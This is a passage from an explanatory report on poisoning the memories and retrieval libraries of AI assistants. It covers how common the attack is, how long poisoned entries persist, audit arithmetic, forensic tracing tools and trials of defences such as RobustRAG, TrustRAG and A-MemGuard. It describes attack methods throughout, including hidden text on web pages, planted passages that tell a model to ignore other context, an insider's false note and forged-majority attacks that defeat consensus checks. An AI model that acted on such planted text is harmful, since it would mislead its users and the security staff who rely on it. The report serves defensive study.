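Microsoft shows a successful memory write, but the website in the demonstration is fictional. It also gives an invented example of a finance chief whose company signs a contract worth millions after an assistant recommends a supplier. Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. The 50 prompts are good evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants' memories, but they do not establish that any particular assistant stored one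 of these memories or changed its recommendations as a result.

Databases of AI incidents don't always keep this distinction. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* classes the finding as an incident, on the grounds that harm has occurred because Microsoft tracked actual attempts. An AI system wrote that explanation and a summary that wrongly gives the number of companies as over 50, apparently by confusing companies with prompts. By contrast, PromptRiskDB's *Hacking ChatGPT’s Memories with Prompt Injection* labels Rehberger's demonstration with the Google Doc an "exercise". Counting entries in such databases without checking the labels could give a misleading idea of how often people come to harm.

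### How common the attack is

Microsoft concludes from the number and variety of the prompts that the technique is already widespread. But David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly. He says most of the examples come from security researchers, so companies have time to prepare.

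The two statements can be reconciled because they are about different people. Microsoft found businesses that wanted free advertising, while Kasabji is describing intruders who would use a false memory to keep covert access to a company's systems. Microsoft reports no hackers or scammers among its 31 companies. Even for advertising, 31 companies is weak support for "widespread" when the sample size is unknown.

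Other warnings from 2026 add little evidence of real attacks. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, written for the security company Forcepoint, centers on a plausible scenario that Forcepoint constructed. As TechRadar recounts it, an assistant reads a travel page with hidden text and recommends the attacker's booking service a month later. TechRadar also notes that researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. These demonstrations show that the weakness is common among major products, but not how often anyone exploits it.

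A lack of known cases is only partly reassuring, because such cases are hard to notice. Kasabji points out that there may be no malware, stolen password or compromised account for ordinary security tools to find, and that the effect may come weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. By then the user may have forgotten the web page or email that started it. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary of 2,614 simulated attack sequences. Attacks that changed an agent's behaviour gradually, or took effect only after a trigger, could escape checks that covered one step at a time. Such simulations can show that a detection method fails, but not how many real attacks it has missed.

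The route an attack takes also affects whether it is publicly reported. Microsoft could find the promotional prompts because their text was visible in links sent through email it could examine. The analyst's sentence never leaves the company, and a colleague who came across it would probably take it for an honest mistake and correct it. If the company discovered it was deliberate, it might prefer to deal with the analyst privately. Public reports therefore probably contain more attacks from outside than false notes by insiders, whatever the true numbers are.

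There are also reasons to think deliberate poisoning really is rare. Richard Werner of the security company TrendAI told IT Pro that an attacker generally needs access to, or influence over, a source the agent trusts, so ordinary access controls still help. An intruder who has taken over an employee's account may have quicker ways to profit from it than editing a note and waiting for someone to ask a question that retrieves it. An insider has more reason to wait, because a false note can hide earlier wrongdoing for as long as colleagues rely on it.

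Companies could help settle whether poisoning is rare by searching their own knowledge bases and assistant memories for false entries and tracing who wrote them. If it is rare, almost all of those entries should be mistakes or outdated notes. Neither Microsoft nor Kasabji cites such a search.

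## Persistence and audit: how long a poisoned entry lasts and how it is found

A false entry in a knowledge base usually stays until a person looks for it. The storage software accepts the analyst's sentence about the scanner because it is valid text, and no later step checks it against the real list of scanners.

Ordinary use seldom tests the entry, because most questions have nothing to do with it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that software rarely retrieves a false memory for an unrelated request. When a question does bring up the description, the colleague reads the assistant's answer and sees the text behind it only by opening the saved search. Memories are even less visible. According to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), few users ever open the files where a personal assistant keeps its notes, and changes to those files don't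 show up in the chat.

The entry doesn't lose influence with age either, unless the system's builder arranges for it to. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It notes that a stored record's authority, scope and origin date from when the system saved it, and that systems rarely re-examine them. Research has concentrated more on storing and retrieving such records than on correcting or removing them.

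Some memory systems discard old entries automatically. But *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* warns that rules based on how often or how recently an entry was used may keep bad entries and discard good ones. Such a rule would probably keep the analyst's description if colleagues asked about the gateway most nights.

### Copies that outlive the original

By the time someone deletes the saved search, software may have copied its claim to several other places:

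| Copy | How it comes about | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | An indexing job stores the text and its embedding | The next indexing run |
| Generated description | A model describes the object from its title and other fields | Generating it again from the corrected object |
| Cache | Software keeps an answer or intermediate results to save time | Expiry, or clearing the cache |
| Session summary | Software condenses a conversation that mentioned the claim | Deleting the summary |
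| Derived memory | The assistant saves a conclusion based on the entry | Deleting that memory and any based on it |

The next indexing run corrects the index, provided it deletes old text as well as adding new text. The delay can be short. In the ConfusedPilot tests, Copilot stopped using a deleted report after about 42 seconds.

Session summaries and derived memories have no such link to the original. They are also harder to recognise, because a model has reworded the claim. A search for the analyst's exact sentence would miss a memory stored as an instruction to ignore failures from the scanner range. Rewording can also make a claim sound more certain. In tests by Mao and colleagues, cited in the memory-security survey, agents' notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. Editing those notes reduced the agents' later reliance on the claim.

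Caches can be even harder to inspect. Some systems save the model's internal calculations for a text to avoid repeating them. The same survey describes an experiment in which a model made different decisions when it reused saved calculations than when it recomputed them from the same visible text. The saved calculations still carried information from the context in which the system first made them. An auditor who read only the visible text could miss part of what influenced the answer.

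Removing only the original poisoned entry may achieve little. In a study by Shang and colleagues, also cited in the survey, an agent learned new skills from its earlier ones over several rounds. When the researchers removed the harmful source skills, the agent recovered little of its lost performance. It recovered more, but not all, when they also removed every skill descended from those. They could identify the descended skills because they had a complete record of which skill came from which, and an ordinary product may not keep one. This fits the warning by Yang and colleagues that planted text can have cumulative effects once later sessions retrieve it from memory.

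The team can also restore a snapshot of the whole memory from before the bad entry arrived, which doesn't require tracing what each entry was derived from. But the auditor has to know when the bad entry arrived, and the team loses every good entry saved since then. Restoring a snapshot may also bring back information that a user has asked the company to erase. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed.

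### How many answers one entry affects

Suppose a team asks its assistant 200 questions a day. If 3% of them retrieve the false description and the assistant follows it in half of those cases, the number of affected answers is

200 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 3 a day.

The total depends on how long the entry lasts. If the team audits the library every T days, an entry planted at a random time waits T/2 days on average for its first audit. If each audit finds the entry with probability d, finding it takes 1/d audits on average, which adds 1/d − 1 further intervals of T days:

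mean time to removal = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

| Audit interval | Chance of finding the entry at each audit | Mean time to removal | Affected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 | 45 days | 135 |
| 90 days | 0.6 | 105 days | 315 |
| 7 days | 1 | 3.5 days | about 11 |
| 7 days | 0.6 | 8.2 days | about 25 |
| 7 days | 0.2 | 31.5 days | about 95 |

On these figures, a weekly audit with a 20% chance of finding the poisoned entry each time will find it sooner on average than a quarterly audit that always finds it. The two are equal when the weekly audit's chance is about 14%.

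Some entries last much longer than average. With quarterly audits and d = 0.6, an entry has a 6.4% chance of surviving three audits in a row. An entry that does lasts at least 270 days and affects at least 810 answers.

The calculation assumes a steady flow of questions, a random planting date, immediate and complete removal, and audits that succeed or fail independently of each other. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. The figure of 0.6 may mean that auditors recognise six out of ten false entries every time and never recognise the other four. Repeated audits would then not help with those four, and 105 days would be far too optimistic for them. The analyst's sentence could easily be one of them, since an auditor who doesn't know which addresses the scanner uses will find it as plausible on the fourth reading as on the first.

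Incomplete removal also adds to the number of spoiled answers. If copies in people's memories have a third of the original entry's effect, they spoil one answer a day, or 90 by the next quarterly audit. These are in addition to the 135 that the original spoiled before a perfect audit found it.

Weekly audits of a whole library take 13 times as much reading as quarterly ones. Splitting the quarterly audit into 13 weekly portions would not shorten the exposure, because someone would still check each entry only once a quarter. Reading only the entries that changed each week is much more efficient. If the library holds 2,000 saved searches and people add or edit 40 a week, a weekly reviewer of those changes reads 520 entries a quarter, compared with 2,000 for a full quarterly audit, and reaches a newly planted entry after 3.5 days on average.

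A reviewer who misses the entry that week won't see it again unless someone edits it, so the team still needs full audits. If the team does both and each check has a 0.6 chance of finding the entry, the mean time to removal is about

0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 105 ≈ 44 days,

compared with 105 days for the quarterly audits alone. A review of changes also can't find a description that was true when its author wrote it but became false when the company moved its scanner.

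### Effects that appear late

The calculation is based on three affected answers a day from the start, but some poisoned memories do nothing for a long time. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied such delays in the 2,614 simulated attacks mentioned earlier. The colleague's article in Stuff lists four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering (where a memory takes effect only when a particular cue appears) and slow drift.

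The researchers tracked each agent's behaviour over many steps instead of recording only whether the attack worked in the end. Besides the backdoor and slow-drift attacks that could escape checks on individual steps, they found some "non-monotonic" attacks, in which the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack fully developed. A security team that watched an agent for a few days after a suspicious email might see odd behaviour fade and close the case too early.

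The article gives no detection rates for the four types, so it supports longer testing but doesn't show how long is enough. A Russian technology news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), adds that the study appeared in the journal IEEE Access. It recommends recording where each memory came from, and testing the memory write, the agent's replies and its later tool use as one sequence.

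### Tracing a wrong answer to the entries behind it

An auditor searches for bad entries without knowing whether there are any. Once somebody has noticed a wrong answer, an investigator can trace it back to the entries that caused it.

User reports can reveal a poisoned entry sooner than audits. If one affected answer in 100 led to a report, the team would receive the first report after 100 affected answers on average, or about 33 days at three a day, compared with 45 days for a perfect quarterly audit. But the night-shift colleague, who reads that the failures are scanner noise, has no reason to complain. The report might come only after the company discovers the intrusion in some other way, and tracing would then depend on whether the company had kept the question and the answer.

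Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present a tracing tool called RAGForensics. It needs a question and the wrong answer that a user reported, and works as follows:

1. Fetch the k entries that rank highest for the question.
2. Ask a language model, for each entry, whether it encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
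3. Set aside the entries that do and fetch k again from the rest.
4. Stop once k entries have passed.

The repetition matters because removing a planted entry lets the next one in the ranking take its place. In tests with three attacks on three question collections, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the legitimate texts and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. RAGForensics was still at least 96.4% accurate when the attackers knew how it worked and tried to mislead its judging model.

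Asking the assistant which texts it had used was less reliable. This method missed 17% to 33% of the texts planted with the PoisonedRAG attack, though it found nearly all of those that contained open instructions. The sources an assistant cites are therefore a useful place to start an investigation, but they may miss some of the planted texts.

A wrong answer can also come from the model's own training. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the flagged entries and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, they attribute the mistake to something other than poisoning. RAGForensics needs a specific false answer to trace, so it cannot trace attacks that aim only to produce random errors. It also does not check whether an answer is true, so it would flag unpoisoned entries if a user reported a correct answer as wrong.

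An overlapping group of researchers later found that RAGForensics fails when the attacker disguises the connection between the planted text and the wrong answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, present a successor, RAGOrigin. It ranks the library by similarity to the question and gives the assistant one group of k entries at a time. It stops once at least half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen candidates. Each candidate u then gets the score

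RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3,

where ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the question. SC measures how well a second model can predict the question from the entry, and GC how well it can predict the wrong answer. The tool first puts all three on a common scale. A clustering method then divides the candidates into two groups, and the tool labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

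The researchers tested RAGOrigin against 15 attacks on seven collections, the largest with 16.7 million texts, and report that it outperformed the earlier methods. RAGOrigin also needs a known wrong answer. It divides entries into two groups, one of which always scores higher even if nobody planted anything, so someone still has to read the entries before deleting them. With the analyst's description, ES and SC might help little, because honest notes about the gateway would also match the question closely.

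Other methods change one entry and check whether the agent behaves differently. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves five memories before booking a flight. The most suspicious-looking memory is harmless, while a routine-looking one contains an attacker's payment address. The researchers rewrite one memory at a time to remove any harmful part, then run the agent again from the same point. The agent stops leaking the user's credentials only when they rewrite the routine-looking memory. With five memories, this takes five extra runs, which is acceptable in an investigation but too slow while a user waits. DriftGuard therefore uses the results of these runs to train a model that estimates each memory's risk before the agent acts.

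Changing one entry at a time can fail when two entries contain the same false claim. If the analyst's description and a memory derived from it both attribute the failures to scanner noise, removing only one leaves the assistant's answer unchanged, so neither appears responsible. An investigator can avoid this by also removing related entries together.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared content inspection with counterfactual testing, which checks how the outcome changes when a document is removed. They used documents written to resemble company policy, in a store shared by several agents. Content inspection found none of the responsible documents in 25 scenarios, while counterfactual testing identified the responsible document with 87.5% accuracy and no false alarms. The researchers designed both the documents and the successful method, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. An existing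 diagnostic tool attributed all 64 failures they examined separately to the model, a result that would lead a company to retrain the model and leave the document in the store.

### An audit of the saved-search library

The auditor begins with an inventory of every saved search, listing each search's description, search string, owner, sharing setting and date of last change. This requires an account that can see every search, because an ordinary user's list would leave out those the user isn't allowed to read. The inventory should also cover places that might hold copies, such as search indexes, tickets and assistant memories.

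The auditor next checks who wrote the saved search's description. It may not have been the owner, because other people may have permission to edit the description. If the system keeps a change history or a backup, the auditor can compare versions to find out who added which sentence. Changes made shortly before or after a security incident deserve particular attention, as do descriptions that changed while the search string stayed the same.

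The auditor checks always-loaded entries first, because they are in the context of every question. There are usually few of them, so the auditor can read each one in full and check its factual claims. The evidence has to come from outside the library, because another note in it may repeat the same mistake. For the analyst's sentence, that means asking the team that runs the scanner for its current addresses.

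Retrieval logs, if the company keeps them, show which of the remaining entries the assistant uses most. The order of actions in these logs can also indicate an attack. In *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, Leong (2026) examined agents that look up where to send an email by calling a memory tool. A successful attack requires the agent to recall a stored fact and then send an email, so an investigator can search the log for that sequence. This wouldn't find the analyst's description, which causes no email, or an always-loaded entry, which leaves no lookup in the log.

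*MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) describes records that look harmless when stored but do damage in combination or after a trigger, so reading entries separately isn't enough. The auditor also asks the assistant questions with known answers, worded as colleagues would ask them. If the assistant follows a poisoned entry half the time, a single question misses it half the time, while five independent attempts all miss it about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Identical questions may produce identical answers, so the auditor should vary the wording. When an answer is wrong, the auditor can hide the suspected entry and ask again.

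Before removing a false entry, the auditor saves a copy with its history, in case the company has to establish whether the author meant to mislead. Correcting the description may be enough if the search itself works. To remove the remaining copies, someone then has to run the indexing job, regenerate any descriptions, clear the caches and look for the claim in session summaries and memories. The logs narrow that last step because they show whose conversations retrieved the entry and when.

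The auditor then repeats the test questions in new conversations. The assistant on a fresh test account has no memories, so it may give the right answer while the night-shift colleague's assistant still gives the wrong one. The auditor should therefore run at least some of the tests from the accounts of people who received affected answers, with their agreement. Those people also need to know which answers were wrong, because the colleague may have closed an alert that someone should now reopen.

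### Alerts for unusual changes

Automatic alerts can flag a suspicious change before the next audit. One example is the Palo Alto Networks alert for accounts that don't normally work with knowledge bases. The company advises investigators to check the account and the most recent additions. Repeat alerts within five days are treated as duplicates.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Third-Party or External Knowledge Base Associated to Agent* describes a rule that detects when someone connects an Amazon Bedrock agent to another knowledge base or changes an existing connection. An attacker could use such a change to replace a good knowledge base with a bad one without editing any entries. The rule runs every five minutes and raises medium-severity alerts. Investigators should look for a matching change request, confirm that the company owns the new knowledge base and its data, and find out who uses the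 agent. Elastic warns that planned changes and automated deployments will cause false alarms. If nobody authorised the change, the team disconnects the knowledge base, restores the approved settings and reviews what else the account that made the change did.

Neither rule would fire when the analyst edits a saved-search description in Splunk. A team could write a rule that flags every edit to a shared description for the weekly review. At 40 changes a week, the reviewers could read them all, so the rule wouldn't have to filter edits by suspicious account or wording.

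## Trials of defences

A defence can act when someone writes an entry, when the software retrieves it, or when the model uses it in an answer. Researchers have worked mostly on the two later stages. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* classifies 56 studies of defences. Four protect the store itself, 12 act mainly during retrieval, 21 act mainly after it, and 19 deal with keeping confidential material private.

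### Controls on writing

Permissions limit who can plant an entry, but they don't stop the analyst, who is allowed to edit shared searches. Review adds a second person to check the entry. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes VerificAgent, a system in which people check each candidate memory before it joins a fixed set that the agent can use. As with an audit, review catches the analyst's claim only if the reviewer looks up the scanner's real addresses.

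An assistant can also ask the user for confirmation. GitHub (2026) announced in May that when its coding assistant, Copilot, asks for permission to save a memory, it now states whether the memory is a private preference or a fact that every contributor to the project will see. This helps a careful user avoid sharing a personal habit as a general rule. PerMIT, another system in the memory-security survey, asks the user to confirm the exact value that a tool is about to use. This would help against the attack in which an email falsely reports a colleague's new address, because the user would see the address before the assistant wrote to it.

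Source labels record where an entry came from, and *MemLineage* (2026) explains why they are needed in addition to checks on the text. If an assistant summarises a poisoned document and saves the summary, the model has written that summary itself, in wording no different from that of a legitimate one, so a filter that reads only the text cannot detect the poisoning. MemLineage therefore keeps signed records of which entries each memory was derived from, and checks them before a sensitive action. The label is lost if the system judges the link between the summary and the document to be too weak.

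Labels also have drawbacks. The memory-security survey describes work by Karunanidhi (2026) in which plain false statements got past the content checks. Lowering the rank of entries from untrusted sources restored some accuracy, but a strong penalty also excluded true information from those sources. In the analyst's case, the label would not help, because it would correctly show that an authorised member of the security team wrote the description.

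Screening text before storage has similar limits. Torres and colleagues' AM-Sentry blocked most poisoned memories only at its strictest level, and the injection detector that Dash and colleagues tested missed more than half of the attacks that looked like ordinary content.

### Filters between search and answer

A retrieval filter examines the texts that the search has found and discards suspicious ones before the model reads them. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built one on the observation that PoisonedRAG's planted texts are unusually full of words from the question and the false answer. For each retrieved text d, a small language model answers the question from that text alone. The software then computes

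density(d) = (occurrences in d of words related to the question or that answer) / (number of different words in d),

and discards the text if the result is 0.2 or more. A planted text with 30 different words and 12 related occurrences scores 0.4 and is out. A page with 200 different words and 20 related occurrences scores 0.1 and stays. A second version, the trained filter, feeds this density and three other measurements to a small classifier that has seen examples of planted and clean texts.

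With GPT-4o as the answering model, the results were:

| Collection | Attack success: no filter | Density filter | Trained filter | Accuracy: no attack, no filter | Under attack, density filter | Under attack, trained filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 93.0% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 90.7% | 82.0% | 89.9% |
| MS MARCO | 83.4% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 86.7% | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| Natural Questions | 86.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 83.1% | 77.3% | 80.3% |

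The filters removed nearly all of the attack's effect. The remaining success rate is close to the background rate of 2% to 9%, which is how often GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer with no planted texts.

However, the test was easy. Edemacu and colleagues arranged for each search to return two planted and two clean texts, and passed two texts on to the model. They tested only PoisonedRAG and trained the classifier on texts imitating that attack. They also measured accuracy with a filter only on poisoned searches, so the results don't show how the filter would affect accuracy on a library that nobody had attacked. They conclude that accuracy falls by at most 0.2%, but their results for the trained filter include drops of 3.6 percentage points with GPT-4o and 12.4 points with LLaMA-3.

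The density filter is sensitive to its threshold. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, a threshold of 0.3 gave 76.4% accuracy and 20% attack success. A stricter threshold of 0.1 cut attack success to 5% but also cut accuracy to 62.4%, because the filter removed good texts. The best setting was in between, and a company could find it only by testing on examples of the attack it expected.

This filter would probably work poorly on saved-search descriptions. The density measures how directly a text answers the question, and a good description is short and direct, so an honest note about the gateway could score as high as the analyst's false one.

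Other filters look for odd wording. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how predictable planted and clean texts were to a language model, and found that the two ranges overlapped considerably. Their filter instead relies on the similarity of planted texts to each other. It divides the retrieved texts into two clusters by their embeddings, then discards the tighter cluster if word overlap shows that it consists of near-copies.

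Clustering works only when there are several planted texts. A single planted text was mixed in with the clean ones, and on Natural Questions the attack still succeeded half the time when clustering was the only defence. A rule that allowed only one retrieved entry per author would have the same weakness. It would stop one person from filling the whole context, but an attacker needs only one entry.

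### RobustRAG: a separate answer from each passage

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, took a different approach, which accepts that a planted passage may reach the model and limits how much it can change. Their method, RobustRAG, was the first of its kind to come with a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Retrieve k passages, as usual.
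2. Give the model the question and one passage at a time. It answers from that passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. Count the answers as votes, and return the one with the most.

In an ordinary RAG system, a planted passage can include an instruction to ignore the rest of the context. Here the context contains nothing else, so the passage controls only one vote.

Suppose a night-shift colleague asks whether failed logins from a certain IP address range come from the approved scanner, and the correct answer is no. The software retrieves five passages, four genuine and one planted by an attacker. The planted passage will count as a vote for yes.

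| Honest votes: no | Honest votes: yes | Honest passages that don't know | Lead for "no" | Result with the planted vote | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 to 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 to 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 2 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 to 1 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 to 1 | No |

The guarantee holds when the leading answer's margin among the honest votes is larger than the number of planted passages. The attacker's wording, choice of model and knowledge of the defence make no difference, because each planted passage still gets only one vote. With two planted passages and three honest ones, all three honest passages would have to produce the same answer. If one produced no answer, the vote could be tied 2 to 2.

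The table's last two rows are the most likely to apply to a company's internal facts, because even a large library may hold few texts on one subject. If the analyst's description is the only text about that range of addresses, it decides the vote. The guarantee also protects whichever answer the unpoisoned passages favour, even if it is wrong, so three outdated notes would outvote one correct note even without an attacker.

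An attacker who edits an existing passage, as the analyst might, can do slightly more damage than one who adds a passage. An added passage displaces only the lowest-ranked one, whereas an attacker who edits can choose which genuine passage to corrupt and so turn a 3 to 2 vote for the right answer into a 3 to 2 vote for the wrong one.

Voting works for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers rarely match word for word. For those, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least

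min(0.2n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of passages that gave an answer at all. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords, without seeing any passages. If ten passages give answers, a keyword must appear in two of them, and a word that only the planted passage supplies is dropped. If only five give answers, the threshold is one and the attacker's word survives to the last step. A second version combines the model's predictions for each next word instead of its finished answers.

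Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on web search results, with ten passages per question, one of them planted. Whatever the planted passage contained, they could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of questions with short free-text answers. These are minimums, and the method did better against actual attacks. With the model Mistral-7B, PoisonedRAG's success rate on questions about recent news fell from 80% to 15% with RobustRAG's keyword version and to 11% with its other version. Across all the question-answering tests, no attack on RobustRAG succeeded more than 15% of the time.

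Without an attack, accuracy changed little in most of the short-answer tests and fell by at most 7 points. The loss was greater for longer answers. When Llama 2 wrote short biographies, its quality score dropped from 71.8 to 62.2 with the keyword version. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long, well below ten times, because each call to the model handles only one passage. When half of the ten passages were planted, the guarantee covered no questions.

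RobustRAG also assumes that a single passage can answer the question, but an assistant explaining an incident may need to combine a login record with a list of staff laptops. Putting passages into small groups helps, and groups of three removed the 7-point loss, but grouping leaves fewer votes and a weaker guarantee.

### TrustRAG and the model's own knowledge

The second stage of TrustRAG checks the retrieved texts against what the model learned in training, which the attacker can't edit. The model first writes down relevant information from its training, without using the retrieved texts. It then compares this information with the texts left after clustering, sets aside those that conflict or seem malicious, and chooses which source to rely on for the final answer.

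Zhou and colleagues report these results with Llama 3.1 8B against PoisonedRAG:

| Collection | Attack success, one planted text | Attack success, highest share of planted texts | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 73%, then 9% | 98%, then 2% | 71%, then 82% |
| HotpotQA | 81%, then 18% | 99%, then 4% | 71%, then 74% |
| MS MARCO | 70%, then 11% | 97%, then 5% | 79%, then 85% |

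In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary RAG and the second for TrustRAG. Against TrustRAG, the attack worked better with one planted text than with many, because clustering can't help against a single text. TrustRAG raised accuracy on clean questions, which is unusual for a security measure, though accuracy stayed the same with Mistral Nemo. TrustRAG made three calls to the model instead of one and took a little over twice as long as ordinary RAG.

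Much of this success depends on questions that the model can already answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of the Natural Questions set correctly without a library, almost as many as with one. It answered only 38% of HotpotQA correctly on its own, and TrustRAG let through the most attacks on that set. With one planted text, TrustRAG let through 18% of HotpotQA attacks on Llama but 6% on GPT-4o, which answered 64% of the questions correctly without a library. Other differences between the models may contribute, but the results are consistent with TrustRAG relying heavily on the model's own knowledge. A model would not already have a company's scanner addresses, so TrustRAG would have to rely on the retrieved entries alone.

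Zhou and colleagues also ran RobustRAG's keyword version, with much worse results than Xiang and colleagues had reported. Clean accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 71% to 61% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 76% to 45% with GPT-4o, and answers took 11 to 12 times as long. The attack succeeded 83% of the time at the highest share of planted texts, where RobustRAG offers no guarantee. The two teams used different models and retrieved from different sources, and Zhou and colleagues had a rival method to promote. A company should therefore measure the loss of accuracy and speed on its own questions before relying on either set of figures.

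### A-MemGuard and attackers who adapt

A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues published in 2025, checks an agent's memories against one another. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the agent reasons separately from each retrieved memory. The software scores how far each result departs from the consensus and drops the memories whose reasoning departs too far. It also saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", which the agent consults before later actions to avoid repeating the mistake.

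*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces the number of tasks the system can handle in a given time by about 15%. These figures are second-hand, and the survey says A-MemGuard checks memories before they are saved, whereas other accounts say it checks them at retrieval. How often attacks still succeed depends on how often they worked without the defence, which a percentage reduction doesn't show. Stopping 95% of attacks leaves a 4% success rate if the attack used to work 80% of the time, and 2% if it used to work 40% of the time. The survey's figures also don't show how many legitimate memories A-MemGuard discards.

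The method needs several memories about the same thing. *MemForm* (2026) uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard in a benchmark, which skips the check when only one record is available because there is no consensus to compare it with. Torres and colleagues consider the approach unsuitable for memories that hold plain facts, such as a colleague's email address, because they don't produce a line of reasoning to compare with others.

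An attacker who knows about the consensus check can try to plant enough forged memories to outnumber the honest ones. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard is effective against attacks that plant few entries but fails against FARMA, an attack that builds a majority of forged entries that agree with each other. If three of five retrieved memories are forged and consistent, the two honest ones look like the anomalies. A-MemGuard would then presumably save the honest reasoning as a mistake to avoid, so its lessons would reinforce the attack. The paper proposes a competing defence, SENTINEL, which is a reason for caution about the comparison, but the weakness follows directly from how the check works.

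Other defences have also weakened sharply against adapted attacks, though not always. When Pulipaka and colleagues adapted their attack to a warning in the system prompt, Kimi K2.6 lost most of its protection and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost none. To test TrustRAG, Zhou and colleagues varied the style and logic of the planted texts so that they would cluster less tightly, and attack success stayed at 9% or below on Natural Questions. This is a useful test of the clustering, but they did not try to defeat TrustRAG's comparison with the model's own knowledge.

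*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* finds that few defences have been tested against attackers who know how the defences work, and names RobustRAG as one of the exceptions. RobustRAG can also fail, but its users know in advance how many planted passages it can withstand. Users can't learn this limit from a low attack success rate against a fixed set of planted texts.

### Copilot memories and the code they cite

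Copilot can sometimes check its memories against the facts, rather than against each other as a substitute, because the facts are in the repository. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes memories that Copilot's agents write while they work on a project and share with each other. Each memory contains a claim, a reason for saving it and citations to the lines of code that support it.

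When a new session starts, the software loads the project's most recent memories into the context. Before applying a memory, the agent is supposed to open the lines of code it cites. If the code contradicts the memory or the lines don't exist, the agent saves a corrected version. If the memory is accurate and useful, the agent saves it again with a new date. GitHub chose this over a separate clean-up service because checking a few lines is quick, and it noticed no significant delay in testing.

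Access controls and expiry limit the damage further. Copilot creates memories for a repository only from the work of people with write access, and uses them only within that repository. The repository's owner can review and delete them. GitHub (2026) also set memories to expire after 28 days when it opened the feature to the public in January. Expiry would remove a false memory that nobody used, but the 28 days would restart each time a false memory passed the check. In March, GitHub switched the feature on by default for individual subscribers, so it now affects many more people (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

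GitHub tested the check by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. It reports that the agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories, but does not give the number of tests or a failure rate. The planted memories were also the kind that the check catches most easily. A harder test would use memories citing real lines that seem to support a false conclusion, perhaps because the attacker had written a misleading comment there. The check also depends on the model following its instructions and reading the lines properly.

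There is better evidence that the memories are useful. In a comparison on real work, developers accepted 90% of the changes the coding agent proposed with memory and 83% of those it proposed without it. Positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews rose from 75% to 77% with memory.

Citing code can confirm a claim such as "the project uses this library for its logs", but it provides only weak evidence for a rule about how people ought to work. In GitHub's own example, Copilot notices the same version number in three files and saves the rule that the three must always match. The cited lines prove that the numbers match today, but whether they must match is a decision for the project's developers.

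A personal preference is even harder to check. If a planted memory states that a user prefers a certain supplier, only the user can confirm it. The analyst's note falls between the two cases. The description field contains no evidence for the claim about the scanner, but the company probably has a list of its scanners. If the team required a citation to that list for every such claim, the assistant could look up the entry before repeating the claim, and the analyst would have to falsify the list as well. The scheme would work only for claims that someone else had already recorded.

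### Limits on what retrieved text can trigger

Some designs assume that false or malicious text will sometimes mislead the model, so they restrict what the model can do. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose that the model never call a sensitive tool directly. Instead, it chooses an action from a fixed list and fills in the details. A program with no language model in it then checks the request against rules about who the user is, what the session may do and where the information came from. Another program carries out the action only if the rules allow it.

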